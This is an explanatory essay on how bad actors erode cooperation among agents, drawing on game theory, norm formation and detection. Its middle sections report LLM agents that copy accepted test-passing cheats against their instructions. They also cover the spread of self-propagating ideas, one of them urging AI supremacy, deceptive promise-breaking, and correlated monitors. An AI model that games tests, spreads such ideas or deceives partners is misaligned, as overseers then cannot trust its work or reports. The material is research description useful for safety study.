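In a public goods game, a defector can do more damage than its own missing contribution, even when there is nothing to deplete. Many people are conditional cooperators, whose contributions rise and fall with those of others. In *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, Fischbacher and Gächter (2010) measured people's willingness to cooperate in one experiment and used it, along with what people expected others to give, to explain contributions in a repeated game. They then simulated how contributions would develop.

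One explanation for the familiar decline in contributions is that many people want to give a little less than others do, and that this matters more than changes in what people expect or differences between types of people. As a result, everyone eventually free rides, even though most of them aren't selfish.

A simple calculation shows how this works and what a defector adds. Suppose every cooperator in the seven-player game starts by giving all 20 tokens. In each later round, each gives either the average of what the other six players gave in the previous round or 90 percent of that average. The table shows each cooperator's contribution after ten adjustments.

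| Cooperators' rule | No defectors | One permanent defector |
|---|---|---|
| Match the others' average | 20.0 | 3.2 |
| Give 90 percent of the others' average | 7.0 | 1.1 |

With one defector in the group of six, the average contribution each cooperator sees is five-sixths of what the cooperators gave, so even if they match it exactly, contributions fall by a sixth every round. On payoffs alone, this group could tolerate two defectors, but if its members match one another like this, it can't tolerate even one for long. A faulty agent that keeps failing to contribute sets off the same decline as a selfish one.

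Real people are less mechanical, but they do react to selfish group members. To measure how much, de Oliveira, Croson and Eckel (2015), in *One bad apple?*, identified the selfish participants and then assigned them to groups. Controlling the mix this way is better than watching groups that formed by themselves. Groups with more selfish members did worse. The selfish members gave less, and so did the conditional cooperators around them, whose giving dropped further when there were more selfish members. Telling participants about the mix of types in their group made little difference, which suggests that they were reacting to the contributions they saw.

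The direct damage from defectors can be separated from the cooperators' reaction to it. Two defectors in the seven-player game directly remove 40 of the 140 tokens. If total contributions fall to 60, the other 40 missing tokens come from cooperators who have cut back. The early sign of this reaction is a steady fall in giving among members who had been contributing, while the defectors' behavior stays the same. By then, removing the defectors may not be enough to restore cooperation. In the calculation above, cooperators who give 90 percent of the average keep giving less after the defector has gone, and those who match the average exactly stay at whatever low level they have reached.

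### Contagious punishment among strangers

Conditional cooperation can also be a deliberate threat. Suppose that a large population meets in random pairs to play the prisoner's dilemma, and nobody can recognise anyone else, so a player that has been cheated can't single out the cheat for retaliation. The economist Michihiro Kandori showed in 1992 that cooperation is still possible, and Glenn Ellison developed the idea in 1994. Each player cooperates until someone defects against it, and from then on it defects against everybody. A single defection spreads from partner to partner until it comes back to the player that started it, so a selfish player that is patient enough prefers not to defect first.

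The number of defectors can at most double each round, so a defection takes at least ten rounds to reach 1,024 players. Because defection spreads this fast, players in a large population don't need to be much more patient than players in a small one.

But the threat works only as long as nobody carries it out. One player that always defects, because it is malicious or broken, sets off the punishment in the first round, and the others then have no cooperation left to protect. Ellison himself pointed out that a single "crazy" player would ruin the arrangement, and that assuming a large population has none is implausible.

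In *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020) proved that no cleverer strategy can do better in large anonymous populations. Their model has self-interested players, who maximize their own payoffs, and committed defectors, who always defect. Their argument for the prisoner's dilemma with random partners runs as follows.

1. If a self-interested player switches to constant defection, the population behaves exactly as if it had contained one more committed defector from the start.
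2. Nobody knows how many committed defectors there are. If any given number is about as likely as that number plus one, the switch barely changes what the player can expect from the others. By imitating a committed defector, it can therefore earn almost as much as one.
3. In a Nash equilibrium no player can gain by switching, so self-interested players must already be earning almost as much as committed defectors.
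4. Whenever a self-interested player cooperates, however, it earns less than a defector does in the same round. The two can have nearly equal earnings only if self-interested players almost always defect.

The theorem also limits how much cooperation can survive. Rescale the payoffs to run from 0 to 1, and let c be the smallest amount by which a defector outscores a cooperator in the same round. Let Δ be the distance between the probability distribution of the number of committed defectors among the other players and the same distribution shifted up by one. It is 0 if the two are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Then

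share of rounds in which a self-interested player cooperates ≤ Δ × (1 + c)/c

where earlier rounds count for more than later ones, as in the players' own payoffs. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 used earlier, c is about 0.2 and the limit is 6Δ. If each player independently has a 1 percent chance of being a committed defector, the limits are as follows.

| Players | Expected committed defectors | Highest possible rate of cooperation by the rest |
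|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 75% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 24% |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 8% |

These limits hold however patient the players are. They are tight only when there are many bad actors in absolute terms, even if those bad actors are a small share of the population. For seven agents, the formula gives a limit above 100 percent, so it rules nothing out.

The result depends on several assumptions. Players must be anonymous, meaning that each player's payoff depends only on its own action and on how many others take each action. The number of committed defectors must be uncertain in the smooth way described in step 2. If everyone knew that there were exactly 100 committed defectors, a 101st defector would stand out and Δ would be 1. The theorem also assumes self-interested players in equilibrium, so an LLM agent that cooperates out of habit, even when it would benefit from defecting, may go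 on cooperating.

Visible identities remove the main obstacle, because each player can then keep a separate record of each partner's behavior and refuse to cooperate only with those who have cheated it. Sugaya and Wolitzky point out that this works with any number of committed defectors, but only if the same partners meet again soon enough for the threat to matter, which they don't in a very large population. An earlier draft, *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?*, suggests splitting the population into smaller groups, which restores cooperation, but members lose some of the gains from trading more widely.

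Shared records could replace repeated meetings, as long as players can't edit them. Pei (2025) found in *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* that players who expect to stay long enough almost never cooperate if they can add or remove entries in their own records.

Being able to identify individual members isn't always enough to sustain public goods. In *Bad apples in symmetric repeated games*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023) let the group reward individual members. If some members never contribute, a large population still can't sustain voluntary contributions by rewarding those who do, because a member that gives nothing and can't be made to pay does better than average. Penalties on non-contributors can solve this by removing that advantage.

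The 2020 theorem is more welcome when the cooperation is a cartel. Sugaya and Wolitzky applied the same reasoning to firms that try to keep prices up by restricting output. If an uncertain number of firms ignore the scheme and produce the competitive amount, total industry profits fall towards zero as the number of firms grows.

A log of who met whom can reveal contagious punishment early, even if the players can't recognise one another. When punishment is spreading this way, nearly every new defector will have met a defector just beforehand. If new defectors appear without that contact, the cause is probably something else, such as a change in the payoffs.

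### Setting an example that others copy

The cooperators in these models stop because cooperation no longer benefits them or seems fair. Agents may also misbehave simply because they have seen it done. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports the largest test of this so far, with 17 preregistered experiments on six commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting each model session that submitted work as one agent. Reward hacking means passing an automated check by exploiting its flaws instead of doing the task.

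Vaid gave the agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The agents' instructions were not to write code to get around the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent could submit a correct program that failed the test, or point out the error in the test. A cheating agent made its program pass the test, for instance by having it return the expected wrong answer for that one input.

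Most of the experiments used the model gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' earlier submissions, each labelled "accepted" if it had passed the tests and "rejected" if not. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. One accepted cheat also raised cheating from 9 to 86 percent in gpt-4.1 and from 17 to 58 percent in gpt-5.6-terra.

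Cheating can start without a bad actor. A third of the team agents cheated in the opening round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the agents' instructions saying that code that passed the visible tests would be accepted. With that sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated. Without it, 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated.

Rejecting a cheat reduced copying but did not stop it when other agents could still read the cheat. When Vaid added a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, copying fell from 96 to 68 percent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw those cheats in the record went on to cheat.

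Vaid offers two explanations. The label may act as permission, which fits the effect of the sentence about acceptance and the agents' written reasoning. A cheat also supplies a method. Every honest program failed, so a teammate's cheat was the first working code many agents had seen, which would explain why they copied it even when it was labelled as rejected. The evidence supports both explanations, and they call for different remedies. Withholding approval removes the permission, but agents can still copy the method unless the code is removed from view.

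Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to see how far cheating could spread from one agent. Each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated every round and 64 planted agents were always honest. Where the honest agents kept quiet, cheating rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for the rest.

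That last comparison is only suggestive. Apart from the planted agents, Vaid did not control which neighbours cheated, and a problem that is easy to cheat on would raise cheating among both neighbours and agents. Seeing honest teammates fail may also have contributed to the cheating. In a separate experiment, 14 percent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, while none of those with an empty record did.

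Agents who picked up the habit of cheating on one problem did not always carry it to the next. Within one conversation, 70 percent of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32 percent of agents who had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap shrank to 39 percent versus 32 percent. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

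Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came early. When the cheat had no label, a chat message that named the faulty test and restated the rule reduced the number of cheaters from 54 to 18 out of 84. In teams with one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. In the networks, cheating was at 12 percent after three rounds with warnings, compared with 30 percent without them. But once the cheat had been labelled as accepted in the record, 82 percent of agents still cheated after a warning. A warning placed inside the record had almost no effect.

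Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. This shows that susceptibility isn't inevitable, but the result covers only one model on one kind of task. Vaid mentions another 2026 experiment in which an earlier version, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

These tasks were not social dilemmas, because a cheating agent broke a rule set by the people who assigned the work but didn't make its teammates poorer. The experiments are therefore strong evidence that misconduct can spread through a shared record of work, but weaker evidence that agents would copy a neighbour's overfishing when doing so also destroys something they need.

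In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied the spread of ideas that lead an agent to pass them on, and found this related kind of spread much easier to stop. In one setting, an agent instructed to spread an ideology sent messages to five others working on a software project. In another, agents met in pairs and kept only their files between meetings. Some of the ideas were harmless, such as a love of whales, while others told agents to delete a user's files or promoted AI supremacy over people.

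Harmful ideas generally spread less well, but the AI-supremacy message took hold among Gemini 3 Flash agents, though not among Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4 agents. Agents with a task to do were less likely to spread an idea than idle ones, mostly because the work distracted them. Adding a short paragraph to an agent's instructions, warning it about ideas that try to spread themselves, stopped transmission almost completely. The warning still worked when Papadopoulos and colleagues bred new messages to get past it, and some warned agents persuaded the sender to delete the message. The researchers concluded that the risk was real but limited for now.

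The results in *Mind Viruses* are compatible with Vaid's. The agent received its warning before it met anyone, and early warnings worked for Vaid too. The temptations also differed, because copying a cheat turns a failing program into a passing one, while adopting a stranger's ideology doesn't help an agent with its task. A warning is probably least reliable when the misconduct helps the agent with its task and someone has already approved it. Good conduct can also spread by example, but it has to compete with the benefit of cheating.

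The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes a case outside these experiments. It reports that some of the OpenAI agents that attacked the company Hugging Face in 2026 cited their peers' actions as a reason to continue. Many details were still unclear when Anderson wrote in August.

Imitation is hard to spot by looking for copied text. In Vaid's first experiment, every agent that cheated wrote its own code. A better early sign is a difference in conduct between agents that could see the first violation and similar agents that couldn't. How fast imitation spreads depends on the chance of transmission at each contact and the number of contacts. In the paired meetings in *Mind Viruses*, agents that had copied a message into their standing instructions passed it on 55 percent of the time. At that rate, the message keeps spreading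 if each carrier meets at least two agents that haven't yet adopted it. Agents that had stored the message in an ordinary file passed it on only 17 percent of the time, so each would have to meet about six such agents for it to keep spreading.

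## Setting norms that agents share

Before a group can warn, fine or avoid a bad actor, its members have to agree on which acts are wrong. Suppose four agents share the 100-ton lake described earlier, where they can catch 50 tons of fish a month without depleting the stock, and one of them takes 14 tons in a month. An agent that thinks the limit is an equal share of the sustainable catch, 12.5 tons, will consider this a violation, but an agent that thinks anything under 15 tons is reasonable won't. If the first agent retaliates, the second will see an unprovoked attack and may retaliate in turn. They will also give newcomers conflicting reports about who can be trusted. A norm is a shared standard of which actions are acceptable, and with one in place the agents could agree on whether taking 14 tons was wrong.

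### What a norm adds to the payoffs

Sanctions may be large enough to work only if agents agree on what to punish. In the seven-player public goods game, a player gains 0.77 for each token it keeps. If each of the other six fines it 0.14 per token kept, the total fine is 0.84, which exceeds the gain. If one of the six considers keeping tokens acceptable and imposes no fine, the total drops to 0.70, and a self-interested player keeps every token.

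When members who follow a norm sanction those who break it, they also change the kind of game the group is playing. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, suppose that cooperators fine defectors 3 points without losing any themselves, while defectors fine nobody. Defecting against a cooperator now earns 2 instead of 5, less than the 3 from cooperating. Defecting against a defector still earns 1, more than the 0 from cooperating. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are now both Nash equilibria, so each player's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) attributes this insight to the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri. According to *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance*, she also argues that people follow a social norm on condition that others who matter to them follow it or approve of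 it.

A convention, such as which side of the road to drive on, can work with any option as long as everyone chooses the same one. Once they have, nobody gains by switching. In a social dilemma, a member can gain by breaking the norm, so the norm usually needs support from the reactions of others. Anagnou and Salge define norms more broadly, to include some conventions. They propose testing whether behaviour in a group becomes more uniform, whether the pattern disappears when agents can no longer reward or punish one another, and whether similar groups settle on different patterns.

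Taking away rewards and punishments is the most useful of these tests for resilience. LLM agents that contribute out of habits from their training may keep contributing when other agents can't reward or punish them. They look as if they have a norm, but a newcomer that doesn't share their habit is under no pressure from it to contribute.

A designer's rule can work without the agents agreeing to it. The fishery's software could refuse any catch above 12.5 tons. *A Review of Norms and Normative Multiagent Systems* (2014) distinguishes this kind of control, which blocks forbidden actions, from control through rewards and penalties. A block stops selfish, malicious and faulty agents, but only if the software can recognise the forbidden act. A norm can cover harder cases, such as misleading promises, but stops fewer bad actors. It helps a faulty agent that didn't know what the others expected,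 and it restrains a selfish agent if violations have consequences. A malicious agent may ignore the norm or use it to accuse cooperators.

### Writing the norm into instructions

The quickest way to give LLM agents a norm is to put it in their prompts. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from GovSim, the fishery simulation. Agents cooperated more when they were told in the prompt that the lake would be empty if everyone fished more than a certain amount.

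Agents may not treat a written rule as the group's norm once they see others break it successfully. In Vaid's programming experiments, most agents got around the tests after seeing a cheat accepted, even though the instructions forbade it. In people, rules and reactions to violations seem to reinforce each other. *Punish and Voice* (2013) found that punishment raised cooperation in a public goods experiment when it came with a message about the norm.

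Instructions also reach only the agents whose prompts the designer controls. If the agents belong to different companies, a bad actor's owner can leave the norm out of its prompt.

### Learning the norm from sanctions

Agents can also infer a norm from who gets punished, even if nobody has written it down. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) describes reinforcement learners that do this. The agents can zap one another with a beam, and passing up a chance to do so counts as approval. A public record lists each chance, what the agent saw at the time, and whether it fired.

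Each agent uses the record to train a classifier, a neural network that estimates the probability Ψ(c) that the group would punish in situation c. Training minimises

−(1/M) × Σ [z log Ψ(c) + (1 − z) log(1 − Ψ(c))]

over the M recorded occasions, where z is 1 if the agent fired and 0 if it didn't. This number is small when the classifier gives high probabilities to the situations that led to punishment and low ones to the rest. The agent then earns a bonus for zapping when the estimate is at least 0.5, and pays a penalty for zapping when it is lower. Agents thus learn to punish what the group punishes and to avoid what gets them zapped. A slight pattern in early, random zapping can grow into a norm.

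In one of the two test games, 16 agents can replant berry patches in red, green or blue. A colour grows faster the more patches it has, so the group does best by planting just one. But half the agents get twice as much reward from red berries as from the others, the other half get twice as much from green, and all would rather eat than plant. In the other game, agents have to agree on which of two kinds of pollution to clean. Groups with the classifier were better at settling on one choice, and earned more in both games. They didn't zap less overall, so Vinitsky and colleagues concluded that the improvement came from how the agents used their zaps.

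Agents in the cleaning game still benefited when they learned only from sanctions they had seen themselves, but less than with the public record. A shared log of sanctions is therefore worth having, although a bad actor could corrupt it by zapping cooperators, which would add misleading examples, or by ignoring defectors, which would add approvals. All the agents in these experiments had the same built-in motive to punish with the group, so the results don't show how many saboteurs such a norm could survive.

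The classifier also had to stop learning after 50 million steps. When it kept learning, the group's earnings rose early and then fell. This may be because once agents stop defecting, the record contains no new examples of punished defection, and the classifier forgets the old ones. If so, a long period of good behaviour could leave a group unprepared for its next defector.

Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) also studied practice at punishing, in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*. Eight agents gathered berries worth 4 points each. One colour was poisonous. Eating it reduced the value of later berries to 1 point, but only after 100 steps, and the delay made the cause hard to learn. In some groups the poisonous berry was taboo. An agent that ate it appeared to the others in a different colour, and they earned 15 points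 for zapping it. The zapped agent lost 35 points. In other groups, a harmless berry was also taboo.

Agents learned to avoid the poisonous berry only when their group had a taboo, and they became better at punishing violations before they learned to avoid the berry. Groups with the extra, pointless taboo learned faster because more violations gave them more practice at punishing. An earlier draft, *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2021), reports that the benefit to total earnings appeared only in the middle stages of training.

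Köster and colleagues chose the taboos themselves and rewarded agents for enforcing them. Berries were plentiful and the poison hurt only the eater, so this wasn't a social dilemma. The experiment is better evidence about how agents learn to enforce a rule than about how they resist exploitation. Pointless rules are probably less useful to LLM agents, which have already learned what punishment is from their training.

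Later work has made the norms easier to read. Gupta and colleagues cite a 2024 model by Ninell Oldenburg and Tan Zhi-Xuan, in which agents use Bayesian reasoning to infer which of a set of candidate norms apply. A person can inspect the inferred norms, but the agents can't learn a norm that isn't in the set. LLM agents can avoid this restriction by proposing norms in ordinary language.

### Forming a norm by discussion and imitation

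Gupta and colleagues let LLM agents set their own norm while sharing a fishery. The agents had no formula for how their choices affected their payoffs, and each had to consume a fixed amount every round or starve. They could see how some of the others had done, learn from the more successful ones, and give up some of their own payoff to punish another agent. Each round, every agent proposed a norm in a short text, and the group voted on which one to follow in the next round.

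Each agent started with either an altruistic outlook, such as "Preserve the lake for future generations", or a selfish one, such as "Maximize your catch while the fish are abundant". Groups were altruistic, selfish or mixed. Fish stocks grew three times as fast in the rich environment as in the harsh one. A run ended after 50 rounds, or earlier if the stock collapsed or an agent starved.

In the harsh environment, altruistic groups lasted longer with larger models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1, while smaller models overfished early whatever their starting outlook. In the rich environment, groups of smaller models often did better when they started out selfish, because altruistic groups sometimes caught too little and starved. A norm of restraint can therefore fail if it is too strict. In the rich environment, the choice of model accounted for 28 percent of the variation in survival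 time, and the starting outlook accounted for 2 percent.

Gupta and colleagues then removed the vote, the imitation or both. Groups with only the vote survived for 27 rounds on average, those with only imitation for 18, and those with neither for 16. Selfish groups with only the vote lasted 38 rounds. Imitating the most successful agent may do harm because, in a shrinking fishery, that agent is often the one overfishing. But the vote alone wasn't enough for every model. GPT-4o groups with only the vote lasted 17 rounds, while the other models averaged 32.

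The selfish agents in this experiment could change their minds, so the results are good evidence that some groups can overcome a selfish start by agreeing on a norm. They are weak evidence that groups can withstand a member that always stays selfish.

### How many agents it takes to overturn a convention

A minority that never changes its behaviour can sometimes change how everyone else behaves. *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 194 people in ten online groups. In each round, people were randomly paired to name a pictured face, and they earned money if their answers matched and lost money if they didn't. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers added confederates who always used another one.

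In five groups, confederates made up less than 25 percent of the members, and on average only 6 percent of the other participants were using the new name at the end. In the other five, confederates made up between 25 and 31 percent, and at least 72 percent of the others switched. In one case, a single additional confederate made the difference between failure and success.

A simple model explains why the change is so abrupt. Suppose people remember their last 12 encounters and switch when most of those partners used the new name. If 15 percent of partners use it, only about one in 1,500 sets of 12 encounters will have such a majority. At 25 percent, about one in 70 will. Each convert then uses the new name, which makes further conversions more likely. With a smaller minority, the few converts keep meeting people who use the old name and switch back before enough others join them. Centola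 and colleagues stress that 25 percent is not a universal value.

Among LLM agents, the share varies far more. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran a similar game and found that overturning a convention took between 2 and 67 percent of the population. The lowest figure, a single agent out of 48, came from Llama-3-70B, and the highest came from Llama-2-70B. Populations of Llama-3.1-70B abandoned one of the conventions without any agents committed to the alternative. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and the figures may not apply to newer ones.

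The minority share needed to move the group depended on the name as well as the model. Agents choosing between the letters Q and M had no significant preference at first, but developed one as they played. After one sequence of failed matches, Llama-3.1-70B agents chose M 85 percent of the time, but after the same sequence with the letters swapped, they chose Q only 45 percent of the time. Testing agents one at a time would therefore not reveal how easily a minority could move the group.

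Testing a small group can also mislead. Anagnou and Salge describe a 2026 follow-up by Flint and colleagues that found the collective preference grows stronger in larger populations. Above a certain size, every population that reaches agreement settles on the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about ten thousand simulated ones, depending on the model and the words.

Everyone gains from matching in a naming game, but an agent can gain by defecting in a social dilemma, so these percentages don't show how many defectors cooperation can tolerate. Without sanctions, a few committed defectors could probably overturn a cooperative norm more easily than the same number of committed agents could overturn an equally popular name.

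### Seeding a group with cooperators

The same kind of influence can protect cooperation. In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had teams of five LLM agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against another team. Before each move, team members gave their opinions in turn and then decided by majority vote. The researchers used Kimi-K2 to generate persuasive arguments for cooperating, then fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, on these arguments to produce "seed" agents.

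Teams without a seed cooperated in 24.8 percent of rounds. One seed raised this to 62.2 percent, and a team of five seeds reached 95.6 percent. When a single seed could state its recommendation but not argue for it, the team cooperated 38 percent of the time. Arguments therefore seem to matter more than example. Part of the increase may have another cause, because replacing one member with an agent fine-tuned on general reasoning also raised cooperation, to 41 percent.

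Some of the influence carried over to other models and games. One seed raised cooperation from about 65 to 92 percent among Llama-3.1-8B agents, and from about 41 to 66 percent among Mistral-Small-3.1-24B agents. In a public goods game with no vote, the unmodified agents contributed about an eighth more with one seed and a quarter more with four. The effect also varied with the story used to frame the game. In one series with teams of five, a seed raised cooperation from 38 to 80 percent in a story about sharing computer chips, but only from 32 to 36 percent in a story about a trade war.

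Hsing and colleagues also tried the seeds in Sugarscape, a simulated world where 100 agents trade sugar and spice, both of which they need to survive. When instructed to exploit others, a population of trained agents completed 91.5 percent of its trades, compared with 21.6 percent for untrained agents. The training's effect held in a new setting and under hostile instructions. But the result isn't evidence that a minority of trained agents can spread cooperation, because every agent in the successful population had the training.

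Mixed populations are a better test of that. When seeds made up 20 or 40 percent of a neutral population, trades between two untrained agents succeeded no more often than without seeds. At 50 percent, the success rate rose slightly overall, from 35 to 38 percent, and more clearly late in the simulation. In Sugarscape, a seed reaches one partner at a time, rather than everyone at once as in a team discussion. Untrained agents also become more selfish when their trades keep failing.

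Cooperation partly outlasted the seeds. In teams that had reached stable, high cooperation with three seeds, replacing the seeds with ordinary agents reduced cooperation from 100 to 82.5 percent. But seeds can also spread defection. When Hsing and colleagues put a seed trained to argue for defecting among Llama agents, cooperation fell from 62 to 13 percent.

Seeds will probably work best on members who are undecided or who follow the rest. They may not change a malicious agent or one that has correctly concluded that it gains by defecting, but a team that decides by majority vote can outvote a lone defector. Hsing and colleagues tested cooperative and defecting seeds separately, so it's unclear which would prevail if a team had both.

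### Harmful norms and vague ones

A shared norm isn't necessarily a good one. Some groups in Vinitsky and colleagues' berry game settled on blue, which no agent preferred to red or green, because early planting and punishment happened to favour it. Once members punish each other for breaking a norm, each may have a reason to comply even if all would be better off with a different one. A norm can also protect bad conduct. Anagnou and Salge describe an experiment in which LLM agents, prompted to be bold and vengeful, cheated almost universally in two of ten runs and punished those who punished cheating.

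Norms can also sustain a cartel. The pricing algorithms that Anagnou and Salge describe learned to punish price cuts with temporary price wars. Norms can go out of date, too. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* (2023) warns that machines trained on texts such as old children's stories may perpetuate norms that people have since abandoned. Regular votes on a norm make it easier to correct, but give a persistent minority more chances to change it for the worse.

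Defectors can easily claim to comply with a vague norm. Under "Preserve the lake for future generations", an agent that takes 20 tons from a full lake can point out that plenty of fish remain, while an agent that takes 15 tons in good faith may be falsely accused of breaking the norm. A limit of 12.5 tons each is clearer, but works only while the lake is full. If the stock falls to 80 tons, four agents that all obey the limit will leave 30 tons, which double to only 60, and two months later the lake will be empty. A better norm would limit each agent to an eighth of the stock measured at the start of the month. Four agents would then never take more than half the stock, which is sustainable, and anyone could check compliance against the published catches.

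Sanctions can be ambiguous too. Vinitsky and colleagues' agents zapped one another to compete for food as well as to punish, so a defector could pass off an attack as enforcement. Anagnou and Salge add that LLM agents may respond to a sanction by apologising and promising to change, but then behave as before. In the fishery, the next month's catch is therefore better evidence of compliance than an apology.

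## Detecting bad actors without accusing cooperators

Agents that share a norm still have to find out who is breaking it. If they miss a bad actor, the harm continues. If they falsely accuse a cooperator, the group may lose that member's contributions and give it a reason to retaliate. With stricter detection, agents usually miss fewer bad actors but falsely accuse more cooperators.

### What to observe and who observes it

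As in the fishery described earlier, outcomes can show that some agent is doing harm, but identifying which one requires a record of each agent's actions. Even that record can't show whether the agent is selfish, malicious or faulty.

Messages give some evidence of intent, but bad actors differ in how often they lie. In a contribution game described in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), the Grok agents gave an average of 1.5 of their 20 tokens but rarely lied about it. The Qwen agents gave nothing and broke 13.3 percent of their 143 explicit promises. A monitor that looked only for broken promises would miss most of Grok's defection.

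An agent's private reasoning may show whether it means to keep its word. In *When Agents Lie* (2026), three leading models wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then acted. When agents broke their word, they had usually written in the private plan that they would. Where deception was most common, they had done so in over 90 percent of cases. But in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) told a small model, Gemma 3 12B, to deceive, and the words in its private reasoning were no better than chance at showing whether it meant to keep a promise. Its internal activity separated the cases perfectly, though the test included only 25 in which the agent meant to cooperate. Reading an agent's private reasoning or internal activity also requires access that a company may refuse to give its agent's partners.

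Detection also depends on who observes the agents. An agent's partner has first-hand evidence, but sees only a few of the agent's actions and may itself be the bad actor. A dedicated monitor can see patterns across the whole group, but an attacker who controls it can protect a bad actor or accuse anyone. With a public log that members can't edit, the group doesn't have to rely on one observer.

### Why an honest mistake looks like defection

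Tirapongprasert and Das designed their games to flip 10 percent of actions at random, so an agent that always tried to cooperate would still defect about three times in 30 rounds. Its partner saw the action but not the intention behind it.

Suppose that 5 percent of agents always try to defect, the rest always try to cooperate, and a tenth of all actions are flipped. A defector then defects nine times as often as a cooperator. But an agent seen defecting once has only a 32 percent chance of being a defector, because cooperators are much more common. After two defections in a row the chance is 81 percent, and after three it is 97 percent. A bad actor that defects only occasionally takes much longer to identify.

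Treating each defection as deliberate can end cooperation between well-meaning agents. In one game without messages, an agent defected in round 6 to test its partner, and the two then retaliated out of step until both defected permanently. In a game with messages, a pair recovered from two rounds of mutual defection after one agent said it hoped they could both cooperate again. Across the games, messages raised from 9 to 22 percent the chance that ordinary agents would return to cooperation after mutual defection. Asking for an explanation is therefore a useful first response, although a deceptive agent can give one too.

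### The base-rate problem

Suppose that 5 of 100 agents are bad actors, and a detector flags 90 percent of bad actors and 5 percent of cooperators. On average it flags 4.5 bad actors and 4.75 cooperators, so only about 49 percent of the agents it flags are bad. The share is this small, despite the low error rate for cooperators, because cooperators outnumber bad actors 19 to 1. The table shows what happens when the group adds a second detector whose mistakes are independent of the first's.

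| Rule for accusing an agent | Share of bad actors caught | Cooperators accused | Share of accusations that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector flags it | 90% | 4.75 | 49% |
| Either of two detectors flags it | 99% | 9.3 | 35% |
| Both detectors flag it | 81% | 0.24 | 94% |

Accusing an agent only when both flags are raised nearly eliminates false accusations but misses about one bad actor in five. Accusing an agent when either flag is raised catches almost every bad actor, but it also means accusing nearly twice as many cooperators as bad actors.

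An accusation from the same detector deserves more doubt when bad actors make up a smaller share of the group. If only one of the 100 agents were bad, 15 percent of those flagged by a single detector would be bad actors. If two of seven were bad, the figure would be 88 percent.

How sure the group must be that an agent is bad depends on what it will do next. If expelling a cooperator does five times as much harm as keeping a bad actor, expulsion makes sense only when the chance that the agent is bad exceeds five in six, or about 83 percent. Reaching that level takes two independent flags, but one flag can justify a closer look, which does a cooperator little harm.

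### Why observers running the same model are not independent

The 94 percent figure depends on the two detectors making unrelated mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models make the same one. If each detector wrongly flags a share p of cooperators, and the correlation between their mistakes is ρ, both wrongly flag a share equal to

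p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

With p at 5 percent and no correlation, 0.25 percent of cooperators are flagged by both detectors. With a correlation of 0.36, almost 2 percent are. If the detectors' results on bad actors are equally correlated, only 69 percent of the agents flagged by both are bad, which is too low to justify expulsion in the example above. If the detectors always agree, the second adds no information and the figure returns to 49 percent.

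The value of 0.36 is Gorbett and colleagues' average for pairs of models from the same family, such as different sizes of one developer's model. They used simple classifiers that read each model's internal activity to judge whether a claim was true. Two copies of one model looking at the same evidence will probably agree even more often. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an example of this similarity in which 30 agents running the same model started work on a game at once and 18 of them chose the same name for their code branch.

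Using models from different families helps only a little. The correlation between families was 0.26, which would raise the 69 percent in the example to 75 percent. In the tests, the share of false claims that both models accepted hardly changed. With one type of classifier, it was 9.8 percent for models from the same family and 8.9 percent for models from different families. With another type, it was 8.4 and 8.9 percent.

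Adding more observers soon stops helping as well. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another. If k judges have an average error correlation of φ, they are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

independent votes. The nine judges' correlation of 0.39 made them worth 2.2 votes, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 91 percent of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never be wrong together. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports a similar result for 21 judges of product data, which were worth about 2.6 votes. Its panel still outperformed every single judge, while Kohli's did no better than its best member.

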